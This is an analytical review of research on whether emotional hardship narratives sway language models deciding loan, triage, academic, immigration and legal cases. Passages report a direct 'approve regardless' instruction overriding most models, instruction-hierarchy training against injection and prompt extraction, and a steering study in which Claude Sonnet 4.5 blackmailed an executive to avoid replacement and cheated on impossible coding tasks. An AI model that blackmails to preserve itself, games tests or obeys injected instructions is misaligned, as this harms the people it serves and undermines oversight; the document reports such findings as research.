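The Bayes factor in favor of no effect depends on how large an effect is assumed to be if there is one. Chun and Elkins model the possible effects as a bell-shaped curve cut in half at zero, so that small effects are more probable than large ones, and set its width at 0.3 on Cohen's *h*. A wider curve gives more probability to large effects, so it predicts a result near zero less well. The Bayes factor falls to 6.2 with a width of 0.1 and rises to 62.5 with a width of 1.0. The result is good evidence that the models react less strongly than people are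 thought to, but it can't rule out an effect of 0.01 or 0.02 on the same scale.

They also report a Bayes factor of about 120, which comes from a cruder method based on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC scores a statistical model by how well it fits the data and adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then roughly

*BF*₀₁ ≈ exp((*BIC*₁ − *BIC*₀) / 2)

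where *BIC*₁ belongs to the model that includes an effect of emotional framing and *BIC*₀ to the one that leaves it out. The difference between them is 9.6. The penalty for one extra parameter is the natural logarithm of the number of answers, and the logarithm of 14,618 is 9.59. So almost all of the difference is penalty, and the Bayes factor is approximately the square root of 14,618, or 121. The figure sounds decisive, but it mainly reflects how many answers the researchers collected. If many of these are near-repeats of one another, it overstates the evidence.

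### The three-point margin

The other tool is an equivalence margin, the largest shift that counts as practically zero. Chun and Elkins set theirs at three percentage points in either direction before the test. The whole confidence interval, from −1.7 to +1.4, lies within that margin, so they conclude the two conditions are equivalent for practical purposes.

This conclusion depends on the choice of margin. Chun and Elkins justify theirs by appealing to tolerances in consumer finance (naming the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), medical triage and academic grading. But their reference list contains no official document on these, so readers cannot check whether a regulator or profession accepts a three-point shift. It is safer to treat the margin as their own choice. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a three-point shift would change the outcome for 3,000 people.

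Priest notes that US regulators screen for discrimination with a different kind of threshold, the four-fifths rule, which compares the success rates of two groups as a ratio. A group whose rate is below 80% of the other's raises a concern, although smaller differences may count too. If a lender approves 35% of one group, the ratio falls below four-fifths when it approves less than 28% of the other, a gap of more than seven points. If it approves 10% of the first group, a gap of just over two points is enough. A fixed margin of three points is therefore stricter than the rule in the first case and more lenient in the second. The rule was not written to compare emotional and neutral letters, but these examples show why the same margin may not suit every decision.

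Priest used a margin of one point for differences between groups, along with limits on the ratio and on Cohen's *h*. These limits are not official either, since Priest chose them after seeing the main results and presents them as rough benchmarks. But with a one-point margin, the main run by Chun and Elkins would have been inconclusive, because its interval extends beyond one point in both directions.

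### How the claims changed between versions

Chun and Elkins revised the paper substantially in early 2026. In the January abstract, they listed law among the domains they had tested, although the third set of cases consisted of academic appeals. The revised abstract lists education instead. In the January conclusion, they also included legal adjudication among the fields where such models could provide consistent decisions, though they had tested no legal cases. A later side study of five immigration cases involves some law.

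The researchers increased the number of models from six to eight and the main temperature from 0 to 0.7. In January, they wrote that models were 110 to 300 times less susceptible than people, but they have since reduced this estimate to "roughly 100-fold". They also added a more cautious Bayes factor of 18.7 alongside the BIC figure, which was 109 in the first version.

The revision still contains an error in reasoning. Chun and Elkins argue that the study was large enough because the observed effect is far smaller than the smallest effect they could reliably detect for a single prompt. But a study is likely to miss an effect that small. Their conclusion depends on the pooled data, which are much more sensitive.

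### What nine clear-cut cases can show

A hardship letter has little room to affect the decision when an applicant scores 672 and the minimum is 680. Sympathy influenced the judges where the law was open to argument, so the models' near-zero drift on clear-cut cases may be due more to the clarity of the cases than to any special resistance in the models.

The design also limits how much drift can appear in the average. In three of the nine cases approval is already correct, so a sympathetic narrative can't cause a wrongful approval. If narratives raised wrongful approvals by 4.5 points in each of the other six, the average across all nine would rise by only 3 points. But no refusal case moved towards approval by more than 0.4 points, so averaging did not obscure a large effect of this kind. The largest change was in the breathing case, where models gave the patient priority 3.1 points less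 often after an emotional narrative. This is just outside the equivalence margin, but its confidence interval includes zero.

Chun and Elkins reply that they claim stability only for rule-bound tasks with explicit criteria, which is a fair defense of their own conclusion. They also tested three borderline cases, and one of these, the mortgage case, produced the largest shift in any of their experiments. Anyone extending the finding to a court or a benefits agency would need to know how many of its decisions resemble that case.

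A related worry is that the 14,618 answers all come from nine sets of facts. Asking about the same applicant hundreds of times does not show what would happen with another applicant. *Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues) shows how much this can matter. It tested whether praise or threats in a prompt change how well models reason, and differences between questions accounted for about half of the variation in the results. It criticises earlier work for claiming large benefits from emotional prompts on the basis of 13 to 20 questions. Its own tests used between 200 and 1,319 per condition.

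Chun and Elkins partly address the problem by analyzing the answers grouped by model. Their appendix also describes a confidence interval that keeps answers from the same model, case and condition together. However, the interval they report, about 1.55 points on either side, is almost exactly as wide as one that treats all 14,618 answers as independent.

A simple way to allow for the repetition is to treat each case as a single observation. The nine changes in the table average −0.4 points, with a standard 95% interval from about −1.3 to +0.5. This average differs from the headline figure of −0.1 because the pooled rates depend on how many valid answers each case returned in each condition. The interval is still well inside the three-point margin, so repetition alone does not explain the result. The calculation can't correct for how the cases were selected. Two researchers wrote all nine,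 and an institution's real files could differ from them in ways that matter.

Chun and Elkins acknowledge that no human raters assessed whether the emotional narratives were moving. The researchers assigned the intensity levels themselves, so the lack of a larger effect at higher levels is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. If the strongest narrative would not move most loan officers, it is unremarkable that it doesn't change a model's decisions.

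They do answer the related complaint that weather reports and baseball scores are an odd comparison for a personal appeal. They argue that these texts differ from the appeal in both subject and emotion, which makes the contrast as large as possible, so a neutral text about the applicant's finances should, if anything, produce a smaller effect. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help if the appeals themselves are weak.

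Other researchers have checked their texts more carefully. For *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), three people sorted short stories by emotion: anxiety, sadness, anger or happiness. Language models also sorted them and matched the intended emotion 96% of the time. Sorting shows which emotion a text expresses, but not how strongly the text would affect a decision.

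### The models tested and those in use in late 2026

None of the eight models is from Google, and some were already old or small at the time, such as Mistral-7B from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024. The larger commercial models did better. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3-0324 and Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with one another on every decision, and GPT-5 Mini agreed with each of them 99.3% of the time. The much stronger models of late 2026 are unlikely to have more trouble comparing 672 with 680. But resistance to emotional framing does not necessarily improve along with arithmetic, and nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the benchmark on the newer models.

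A few studies resemble parts of this test. *Decision Models* (2026) includes GPT-6 Sol among eleven tested configurations and uses 25 pairs of cases in which one relevant fact changes, much like the changed-evidence condition. Its other pairs test scrambled characters and inserted instructions, not emotional stories. Joshi and colleagues ran 28,000 trials on five leading models from 2026. Accuracy differed by only 0.04 points between positive and negative framings. It was 1.3 to 1.4 points lower with both than with neutral wording, but that gap was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. These results support the idea that emotional wording has small effects on tasks with a right answer, but the tasks were reasoning problems that did not involve an applicant or a patient.

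The evidence is less reassuring for advice. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) reports that five of six commercial models were more willing to endorse a premature decision when the user was in distress. However, the users were asking for personal advice, and no rule determined the correct answer.

The benchmark's main run took about nine hours on an ordinary computer, and the fees for all eight models came to $5.35, so time and money are unlikely to be why nobody has repeated it.

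## What the measured stability depends on

A stable test result is of limited use to an institution that doesn't know why the model was stable. If a model disregards hardship letters only because its instructions tell it to, a lender that leaves out that instruction may get different decisions. Chun and Elkins looked for the cause through ablation, which means removing parts of their set-up and measuring the drift again. They also tested less clear-cut cases, stronger stories and a direct order to break the rules.

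### What the ablations removed

The first ablation compared the main run's warning to ignore the narrative with two weaker versions. One labeled the narrative "additional context" and asked for a decision based strictly on the facts and the rules. The other labeled it an "applicant statement" and gave no instruction about it. The drift was −0.4 points with the full warning, −1.1 with the "additional context" version and +1.0 with the "applicant statement" version.

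Chun and Elkins report these results for all eight models, but they write in an appendix that only open models took part, because commercial providers restrict changes to the system prompt. The total of 8,591 answers is consistent with eight models, so the appendix is probably left over from an earlier version.

Without the instruction, the underwriter's rules still excluded hardship stories, and the letter was still set apart from the case facts. The next ablation removed these two cues separately and together. With both removed, the story was one more field in the list of case facts, no rule mentioned it, and the drift rose to +2.4 points. Placement seemed to matter more than the rules, since moving the story in among the facts added 2.3 points on average and deleting the rules added 0.9, but neither increase is distinguishable from chance. Chun and Elkins give no interval for the placement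 effect, but their other figures imply one of roughly ±3.5 points.

That version comes closest to a real file, although the letter still had its own labelled field. In a doctor's notes or a witness statement, the emotional content and the relevant facts may appear in the same sentence.

The answer format could also have helped keep decisions stable, since the model had to list the inadmissible material it ignored. When Chun and Elkins reduced the format to a decision and the numbers of the rules applied, the drift was −0.1 points. When they let the models answer in ordinary prose, it was −0.8. They also replaced familiar thresholds with odd ones, such as a minimum credit score of 723. The three models tested this way decided every case correctly with both kinds of narrative, so they had not simply memorised the usual cut-offs.

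Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give a sad story more opportunity to influence the result or might make the model apply the rules more carefully. Chun and Elkins tested two such models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and found zero drift in each individual case. The average drift was −1.4 points only because more answers were missing in some conditions than in others.

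Finally, Chun and Elkins tested Qwen3 8B as a base model, before any instruction tuning. It failed to follow the required format in 68.3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for two instruction-tuned models, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3-8B. They conclude that the stability is a property of instruction-tuned models, but the experiment mainly shows that a base model can't reliably follow the format. Its 152 valid answers are too few to tell whether it was easily swayed or not swayed at all. The comparison also didn't include the tuned version of Qwen3 8B, so the models differed in more than their tuning. And because all eight models in the main run had also gone through preference training, the results can't show which stage of training matters.

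| Change to the set-up | Drift in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about the narrative | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against narratives, story among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Shorter answer format | −0.1 | −3.5 to +3.3 |
| Answers in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Unfamiliar thresholds | +0.2 | −7.3 to +7.7 |
| Reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
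| Base model | −2.1 | −17.6 to +13.9 |

Every interval in the table includes zero, so none of these tests detected an effect. But every interval also extends beyond three points on at least one side, so none of them shows equivalence by Chun and Elkins's own standard. When they describe such a result as within the margin, only the point estimate is. They also write that eight of ten experiments fall entirely within the margin, but according to the intervals in their summary, only three of twelve do: the main run, the run at a temperature of 0 and the test with a direct order to approve. With the strongest cues removed, the data are still compatible with emotional narratives producing almost six extra approvals per hundred applications.

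However, the intervals may be wider than necessary. In the test with unfamiliar thresholds, every model had the same approval rate for emotional and neutral files in every case, yet the interval is 15 points wide. The calculation pools cases that call for approval with cases that call for refusal and treats the difference between them as random variation. Comparing emotional and neutral files case by case would avoid this and might well show equivalence. Collecting more answers would also narrow the intervals, and Chun and Elkins estimate that repeating ten of their experiments would cost only about $65.

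### Borderline cases

Three further cases were meant to have no obvious answer, but the loan case had one. The applicant's credit score was exactly 680 and debts took up 39.8% of income, which satisfies the rules, and the models approved the loan every time. In the medical case, the patient had a blood oxygen level of 92%, a heart rate of 118 and intermittent confusion. The models gave this patient priority about three-quarters of the time, and the emotional narrative changed the rate by −0.6 points, with an interval of about 11 points on either side.

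In the academic case, by contrast, the rules asked for a draft showing "substantial progress", and the student had completed 40% of the work. Emotional narratives raised approvals by 8.2 points, the largest average shift Chun and Elkins found in any single case, although the interval (−1.5 to +17.9) includes zero. Across all three borderline cases, the drift was +2.3 points (−2.7 to +7.1).

The rise in approvals in the academic case came from two models, Llama-3-8B (up 50 points) and Grok 4.1 Fast (up 36.8 points), which implies that approvals fell slightly on average across the other six. Grok had agreed with the other leading commercial models on nearly every clear-cut decision, so its skill with clear rules did not keep its approvals from rising here. This resembles the results for judges in hard cases.

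But the evidence is limited. Each model gave about 20 answers per condition, all based on one emotional text and one neutral text, so some other difference between the two texts' wording could explain the result. The base-model comparison also casts doubt on the result for Llama-3-8B, whose average drift there was zero across twelve cases, apparently the nine main ones and these three. A 50-point rise in one case would have added about four points to that average, unless other cases offset it. Chun and Elkins treat the finding as a hypothesis for a larger study, which seems right.

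### Immigration rules

The immigration study had five cases, each with a fixed requirement, such as a minimum income for a sponsor or 913 days of physical presence for naturalization. Chun and Elkins left out rules with many waivers because an applicant's story could be legally relevant under those rules. The drift was +0.8 points, with an interval from +0.4 to +1.1, which is detectable but well within the three-point margin.

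The average is misleading, though, because nearly all of it comes from Llama-3-8B, which had a drift of +6.1 points. The interval for that model runs from +3.2 to +8.7, so even the low end is outside the margin. Six of the other seven models had a drift of exactly zero, and Mistral-7B's was −0.2 points. A lender or agency that uses a single model needs to know how that model behaves, because an average over eight can hide one model's failure.

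Llama-3-8B was also poor at the task itself, passing only 45.4% of the checks in which a relevant fact changed, compared with 80.5% across all models. A model that applies a rule unreliably may be easier for a story to influence. But Mistral-7B did even worse on these checks and showed almost no drift, so weak rule-following doesn't always make a model susceptible.

The most harrowing narratives, of torture and persecution, accompanied an asylum case about a 365-day filing deadline. They had no effect on any of the eight models. The largest shift, +2.1 points (+0.9 to +3.2), was in the naturalization case. If emotional intensity determined the size of the shift, one would expect a larger shift in the asylum case than in the naturalization case. These figures warrant some caution because the interval Chun and Elkins print for a fifth case, on required wages, does not contain the estimate for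 that case.

### Stronger stories and direct orders

Chun and Elkins also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 27 narratives designed to be more persuasive. Some maximized emotional appeal, some hinted at relevant evidence, and others used authority or social pressure. The overall drift was +0.6 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +4.8. The purely emotional narratives had the largest estimate, +1.2 points. This was a pilot with only five answers per prompt for each model, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

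The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decisions differed, was 43.2% overall and 48.2% with the most emotional narratives, compared with 2.9% in the main run. If the stories had reversed that many decisions, the reversals in each direction would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. The appendix doesn't explain the high rates, but the analysis may have paired answers to different cases by mistake. When a third of all answers are approvals, two answers picked at random differ about 44% of the time (2 × ⅓ × ⅔), which is close to the overall flip rate. Until someone checks the pairing, the flip rates are not good evidence of whether the stories changed decisions.

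A direct order had a much larger effect than any story. When Chun and Elkins inserted a line telling the model to approve regardless of the rules, approvals rose from 33.8% to 84.8%. They rose by only 0.1 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, but by 47 to 70 points for the other seven models. DeepSeek V3-0324 and Llama-3.3-70B approved everything. An institution that tests only for resistance to stories could therefore badly misjudge how easily its model can be manipulated.

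The line was at the top of the instructions, before the description of the model's role, where a lender would normally write and an applicant could not. The test therefore shows what happens if someone gains control of the instructions, but it doesn't measure how often a model would obey the same line inside an applicant's letter.

### Do models rank their instructions?

Chun and Elkins favor the explanation that models learn to prioritize the institution's instructions. This draws on *The Instruction Hierarchy*, by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), which argued that models were vulnerable because they often gave text from strangers the same authority as the developer's instructions. The paper proposed that models give the highest priority to the system message, which only the developer can write, then to the user's messages, and then to outside material such as web pages.

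Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the ranking by training it on conflicts between levels. The model learned to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the developer's purpose. If the instruction conflicted with that purpose, the model learned to answer as if the instruction were absent, a technique they call "context ignorance". For example, if the developer asks for the main verbs in a text, and the text is an announcement that the model is now a greeting bot, the model should list the verbs in the announcement. This training improved defence against attempts to extract the system message by 63%. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. As a side effect, the model sometimes refused or ignored harmless requests.

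Context ignorance is very close to stability as Chun and Elkins define it, because the extra text doesn't change the decision. But the training concerned instructions, and a hardship letter is mostly description. Only part of it works like an instruction, such as the request to consider making an exception in the benchmark's most intense narrative. A model that ranks instructions has a reason to disregard that request, but the ranking doesn't cover how to treat an account of anxiety and despair.

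Mistral-7B first appeared in 2023, before Wallace and colleagues published their method, so training with that method can't account for stability in all eight models. Ordinary instruction tuning might have a similar effect, but nobody has shown that it does here. Chun and Elkins's inference that most of the models rank instructions poorly doesn't quite follow from the success of the direct order. The order was among the highest-ranked instructions, and a model that obeyed it may have had no way to tell that it was illegitimate.

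More recent work suggests that the ranking remains unreliable. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a common diagnosis is that language models lack any mechanism for telling instructions from data. If that is right, an institution can't assume that a model will treat everything in an applicant's letter as information rather than instructions.

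### Reading the story and setting it aside

DeepSeek R1 shows its written reasoning, so Chun and Elkins could check whether it mentioned the narratives. Every reasoning trace for a file with an emotional narrative mentioned the story and explicitly rejected it as irrelevant before applying the rules. These traces averaged 1,938 words, compared with 1,771 for neutral files. The other models' answers also referred to the emotional content. In the main run, 53.9% of answers to emotional files included words such as "hardship" or "distress" in the list of ignored material, compared with 4.8% of answers to neutral files.

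This suggests that the models take in the story and then discount it. However, R1's prompt contained the full warning, so when R1 rejects the story in a trace, it is partly following instructions. Traces from the version without such instructions would be more informative, but Chun and Elkins did not analyse them.

They offer three hypotheses about what happens inside the models and leave all of them untested:

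- The models may represent the institution's constraints separately from the applicant's narrative. Researchers could look for this with probes, small programs trained to detect a given kind of information in a model's internal activity.
- The models may have seen many similar loan and triage decisions in training. The test with unfamiliar thresholds rules out memorised cut-offs, but a model could still have learned the general pattern that underwriters refuse applicants below the minimum.
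- The models may pay less attention to the narrative when they produce the decision. R1's traces count against the simplest form of this idea, because the model plainly used the story in its reasoning, if only to reject it.

### Emotion inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, gives a reason not to rely on written reasoning alone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion. They stress that such patterns do not imply that the model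 feels anything.

Steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity while it runs, can change what the model does. In one fictional scenario, the model learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% with moderate steering towards "desperate" and fell to zero with steering towards "calm". In a set of programming tasks that had no honest solution, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70% when they amplified it equally strongly.

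In the programming tasks, steering the model towards desperation made it cheat more often without leaving clear signs of emotion in the text. An emotion-related influence can therefore affect a model's behavior even when its written reasoning looks calm. The finding that R1's decisions stayed the same still holds, but its reasoning traces can't show why they did.

Hardship letters probably do activate such vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues tested messages that described an emotional situation without naming the emotion, and the vectors generally matched the situation. In their example for desperation, the user had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings left and had just received an eviction notice. As the model began its reply, the "loving" vector became more active whatever the user's mood, and the user's desperation did not simply carry over. Steering towards the "loving" vector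 made the model more sycophantic. A sad letter could therefore make a decision more lenient, but nobody has shown that this happens when a model applies a credit threshold. Steering also changes the model's activity artificially, so its effects may be much larger than those of a letter.

Instruction tuning and later training don't seem to remove these patterns. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with its base version and found that the vectors responded to prompts in broadly similar ways, though training had shifted the model towards quieter states such as "reflective" and "gloomy". If training makes models stable on loan files, it probably does so by changing how they use emotional information rather than removing it.

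*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, across nine small models from five families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who did not know which texts had been steered agreed that steering between joy and anger shifted the tone as intended, although steering towards anger made the text incoherent. A change of tone is a much weaker result than a change of decision. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes steering from putting emotional language in the prompt, which is all an applicant can do. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* reports that emotional prompts can also affect some decisions made in a sequence.

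Researchers could connect the two lines of work by measuring emotion vectors while an open model decides the benchmark's cases. They could then steer the model along those vectors by about as much as a hardship letter changes its activity. If the model still refused the applicant with a score of 672 but became more lenient about "substantial progress", the stability would more likely come from the clarity of the credit rule. If neither decision changed, that would strengthen the case for a more general resistance to emotional framing.

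## Sympathy in experiments with simulated judges and jurors

Courts often decide cases on which competent lawyers disagree, so they are a harder test of stability than a fixed credit threshold. Three recent studies put language models in the place of judges or jurors. In two of them, real judges had already decided the same case from nearly the same documents, so people and models can be compared more closely than in Chun and Elkins's work.

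### One appeal, two defendants

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from the war-crimes case of Momčilo Perišić, chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army. Perišić had supported a Bosnian Serb army that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting those crimes, but its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not shown that his help was "specifically directed" at them. The judges in the experiment had to decide whether the law requires prosecutors to show specific direction.

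The judges received a statement of agreed facts, briefs from both sides, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. The experiment independently varied the earlier decision and the defendant. The decision held either that specific direction is unnecessary, which favours upholding the conviction, or that it is necessary, which favours overturning it. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who deeply regretted the violence and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The judges were free to depart from the precedent but were supposed to disregard the defendant's character.

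Judges upheld one man's conviction 45 percentage points more often than the other's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and policy but did not mention what kind of man the defendant was.

In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools and compared their decisions with those of 31 of the judges. The students followed the precedent and disregarded the defendant's character, the opposite of what the judges did.

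### GPT-4o decides the same appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They told the model that it was an appeals judge at the tribunal and ran each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. The percentages are calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

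| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The largest difference between GPT-4o and the judges is in the first row, where sympathy favors Horvat but precedent favors upholding his conviction. GPT-4o upheld it every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges did. Over both precedents, GPT-4o upheld 90% of convictions for Horvat and 84% for Vuković, so it was slightly harsher on the sympathetic defendant, but the difference is not statistically significant. With 50 runs per defendant, the 95% interval for that difference extends about 13 points on either side, so the experiment is far too small to show equivalence within a margin like Chun and Elkins's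 three points.

GPT-4o responded to precedent, upholding 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured upholding and 76% when it favoured overturning. It responded less than the students did, perhaps because appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review and the model had learned to do the same. Posner and Saran call the model formalist, meaning that it decides by the legal rules and disregards sympathy and wider consequences.

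The model's individual rulings were much less stable than its averages. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same inputs and random seeds, which should have reproduced the original answers, but 24 rulings changed, roughly as many as one would expect if the seeds had no effect. A defendant could therefore win or lose depending on when someone ran the program, even though his character had no detectable influence. A test that measures only the effect of sympathy will miss this noise.

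### How firm the human result is

The comparison includes very few human judges. Spamann and Klöhn corrected the rulings of three judges who had voted to overturn although their written reasons supported upholding the conviction. In the corrected data, judges upheld 56% of convictions for Horvat and 93% for Vuković. This 37-percentage-point gap gives a Cohen's *h* of about 0.92, above the human range that Chun and Elkins cite.

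Nearly all of the gap comes from the first row of the table. The percentages imply that this row contains only ten judges, six of whom overturned the conviction. When the precedent favoured overturning, the judges treated the two defendants almost alike. This is odd, because a judge who sympathised with Horvat could more easily have ruled for him with a precedent on his side. Posner and Saran point out the anomaly that judges upheld Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured overturning it, and suggest that the small sample may explain this. Neither the students nor GPT-4o showed this pattern.

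Posner and Saran also question whether the defendant's character was irrelevant. A judge might take remorse as a sign that the man never intended the crimes, and intent can matter to guilt. None of the judges gave this reason, though none mentioned character at all. The two defendants also belonged to different sides of the war, so the judges may have been responding partly to nationality.

*Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), a larger experiment, gave 299 judges from seven countries an international criminal appeal and again varied the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than the effect of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. This supports the finding that judges in such experiments give precedent little weight, but the comparison does not show that sympathy has a large effect.

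### Asking the model to be sympathetic

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was and that real judges often do so. The instruction produced no sympathy effect. GPT-4o often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but wrote that this work did not reduce his responsibility for what he had done during the war. That is a reasonable legal answer, since the reconciliation work came afterwards.

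As a side effect of the instruction, GPT-4o upheld convictions more often and the precedent no longer made a significant difference, although the model still cited precedent in 89% of its explanations. This side effect, rather than greater sympathy, moved its average rates slightly closer to the judges'. Two reworded versions of the instruction, one of which asked about the defendant's regret, gave similar results.

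In another test, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 judges would vote. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold (68% or 72%) in all four versions of the case, whereas the real rates ranged from 40% to 100%. They also asked it to decide Horvat's case as a legal realist, who believes judges do and should look beyond formal rules to morality and consequences. It upheld the conviction every time and defended the rule in policy terms.

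Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o has learned the official account of judging, in which judges apply the law and keep their feelings out of it. Judges give that account in their opinions, and the model learned from such texts. This could explain why GPT-4o disregards sympathy even when asked to consider it. But the experiments don't test this explanation directly, and newer models have behaved less uniformly.

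### Other models on the war-crimes appeal

Posner and Saran ran the experiment 14 more times, covering seven models at various temperatures. In 12 of these runs the model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. None of the six runs that used summarised documents showed a sympathy effect. The eight runs with the full documents were more mixed:

- Gemini 3 Pro showed no sympathy effect at either temperature.
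- Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both temperatures.
- GPT-4.1 favoured him at a temperature of 1.0 but not at 0.7.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at 0.7 and showed no effect at 1.0.

The summaries were necessary because the trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o. Posner and Saran think the summaries may have removed subtle cues about the defendant's character that models with the full documents could pick up. This is doubtful, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, and GPT-4o received both word for word. The two versions of the trial judgment differed only in the defendant's name and nationality. No model decided the case with both the summaries and the full documents, so the difference could just as well be due to the models.

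These results weaken the general claim that language models ignore sympathy. Three of the eight runs with full documents showed the same bias as the judges, and a fourth showed the opposite bias. An institution could not have predicted Llama 4 Scout's behaviour from Gemini 3 Pro's, or GPT-4.1's behaviour at one temperature from its behaviour at another.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute more ordinary for a US judge than a war-crimes appeal. A woman was severely injured as a passenger in a friend's car, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full sum, while Kansas law, as the case presented it, capped such damages at $250,000. The judges only had to decide which state's law applied.

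Which state's law applies depends on where the court sits. Wyoming courts follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota courts follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived at the time. They also varied whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. A judge swayed by sympathy would favour Kansas law if the driver was more sympathetic and Nebraska law if the passenger was.

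Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same documents to GPT-5, with 25 runs for each of the eight versions. In all 200 runs, it chose the law that the researchers had designated as correct. The judges did so 52% of the time. They did so more often under Wyoming's rule (10 out of 13) than under South Dakota's standard (22 out of 48), but the difference was not statistically significant.

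Sympathy did not appear to sway either the judges or GPT-5. Judges applied the Kansas cap in 33% of cases when the driver was more sympathetic and in 29% when the passenger was. The experiment was preregistered, and its result is evidence against the assumption that sympathy usually sways judges, but it does not show that they are immune. With 61 judges, the 95% interval around the four-point difference runs from about −19 to +28 points, so the experiment cannot rule out an effect as large as the 16-point gap in the forged-visa case.

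Emotion may have influenced the judges in another way. Every version described the passenger's injuries in gruesome detail, and the judges seemed reluctant to limit her compensation. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the designated law called for it in 46%. The two judges who avoided the cap under Wyoming's rule both relied on a public policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to leave an injured person without full compensation, whatever they felt about her character. The sample is too small to establish this, but if they are right, comparing a likeable party with an unlikeable one does not measure the effect of facts that move judges in every version.

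The 52% figure is also a poor measure of how often the judges were wrong. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since it lists several factors and the cited authorities allow exceptions. A judge who applied the law of the place of the accident may have used the discretion that the standard allows. Other rulings were plainly mistaken. Of the 17 judges who chose Nebraska law when both people had lived in Kansas, nine relied on where the two people lived after the accident.

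Other models varied widely in how often they reached the designated answer, but none showed a sympathy effect. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout scored 50%. GPT-4.1 always applied the law of the state where both people lived, even in Wyoming, where the rule is different, so it got every case under Wyoming law wrong and all the others right. The parties' characters made no significant difference under either state's law.

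### Jurors with a personality

Jurors are freer than judges to rely on their own sense of what happened and whom to believe. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of 500 invented US criminal cases that are meant to be controversial. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case has two versions of the defendant, one who fits a common stereotype and one who contradicts it. Twelve simulated jurors with different backgrounds and politics consider each case with and without a courtroom statement from the defendant.

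Wu tested 20 models and reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000. The jurors choose from a list of possible charges or acquit, and each outcome has a severity score from 0 to 15. A statement counts as helping the defendant if it lowers the score.

The statement left the severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. When it did change the verdict, the new verdict was often harsher. Fifteen of the 20 models became harsher on average, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average changes were small, ranging from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some jurors treated an expression of regret as an admission of guilt, or took an emotional speech as a reason for distrust.

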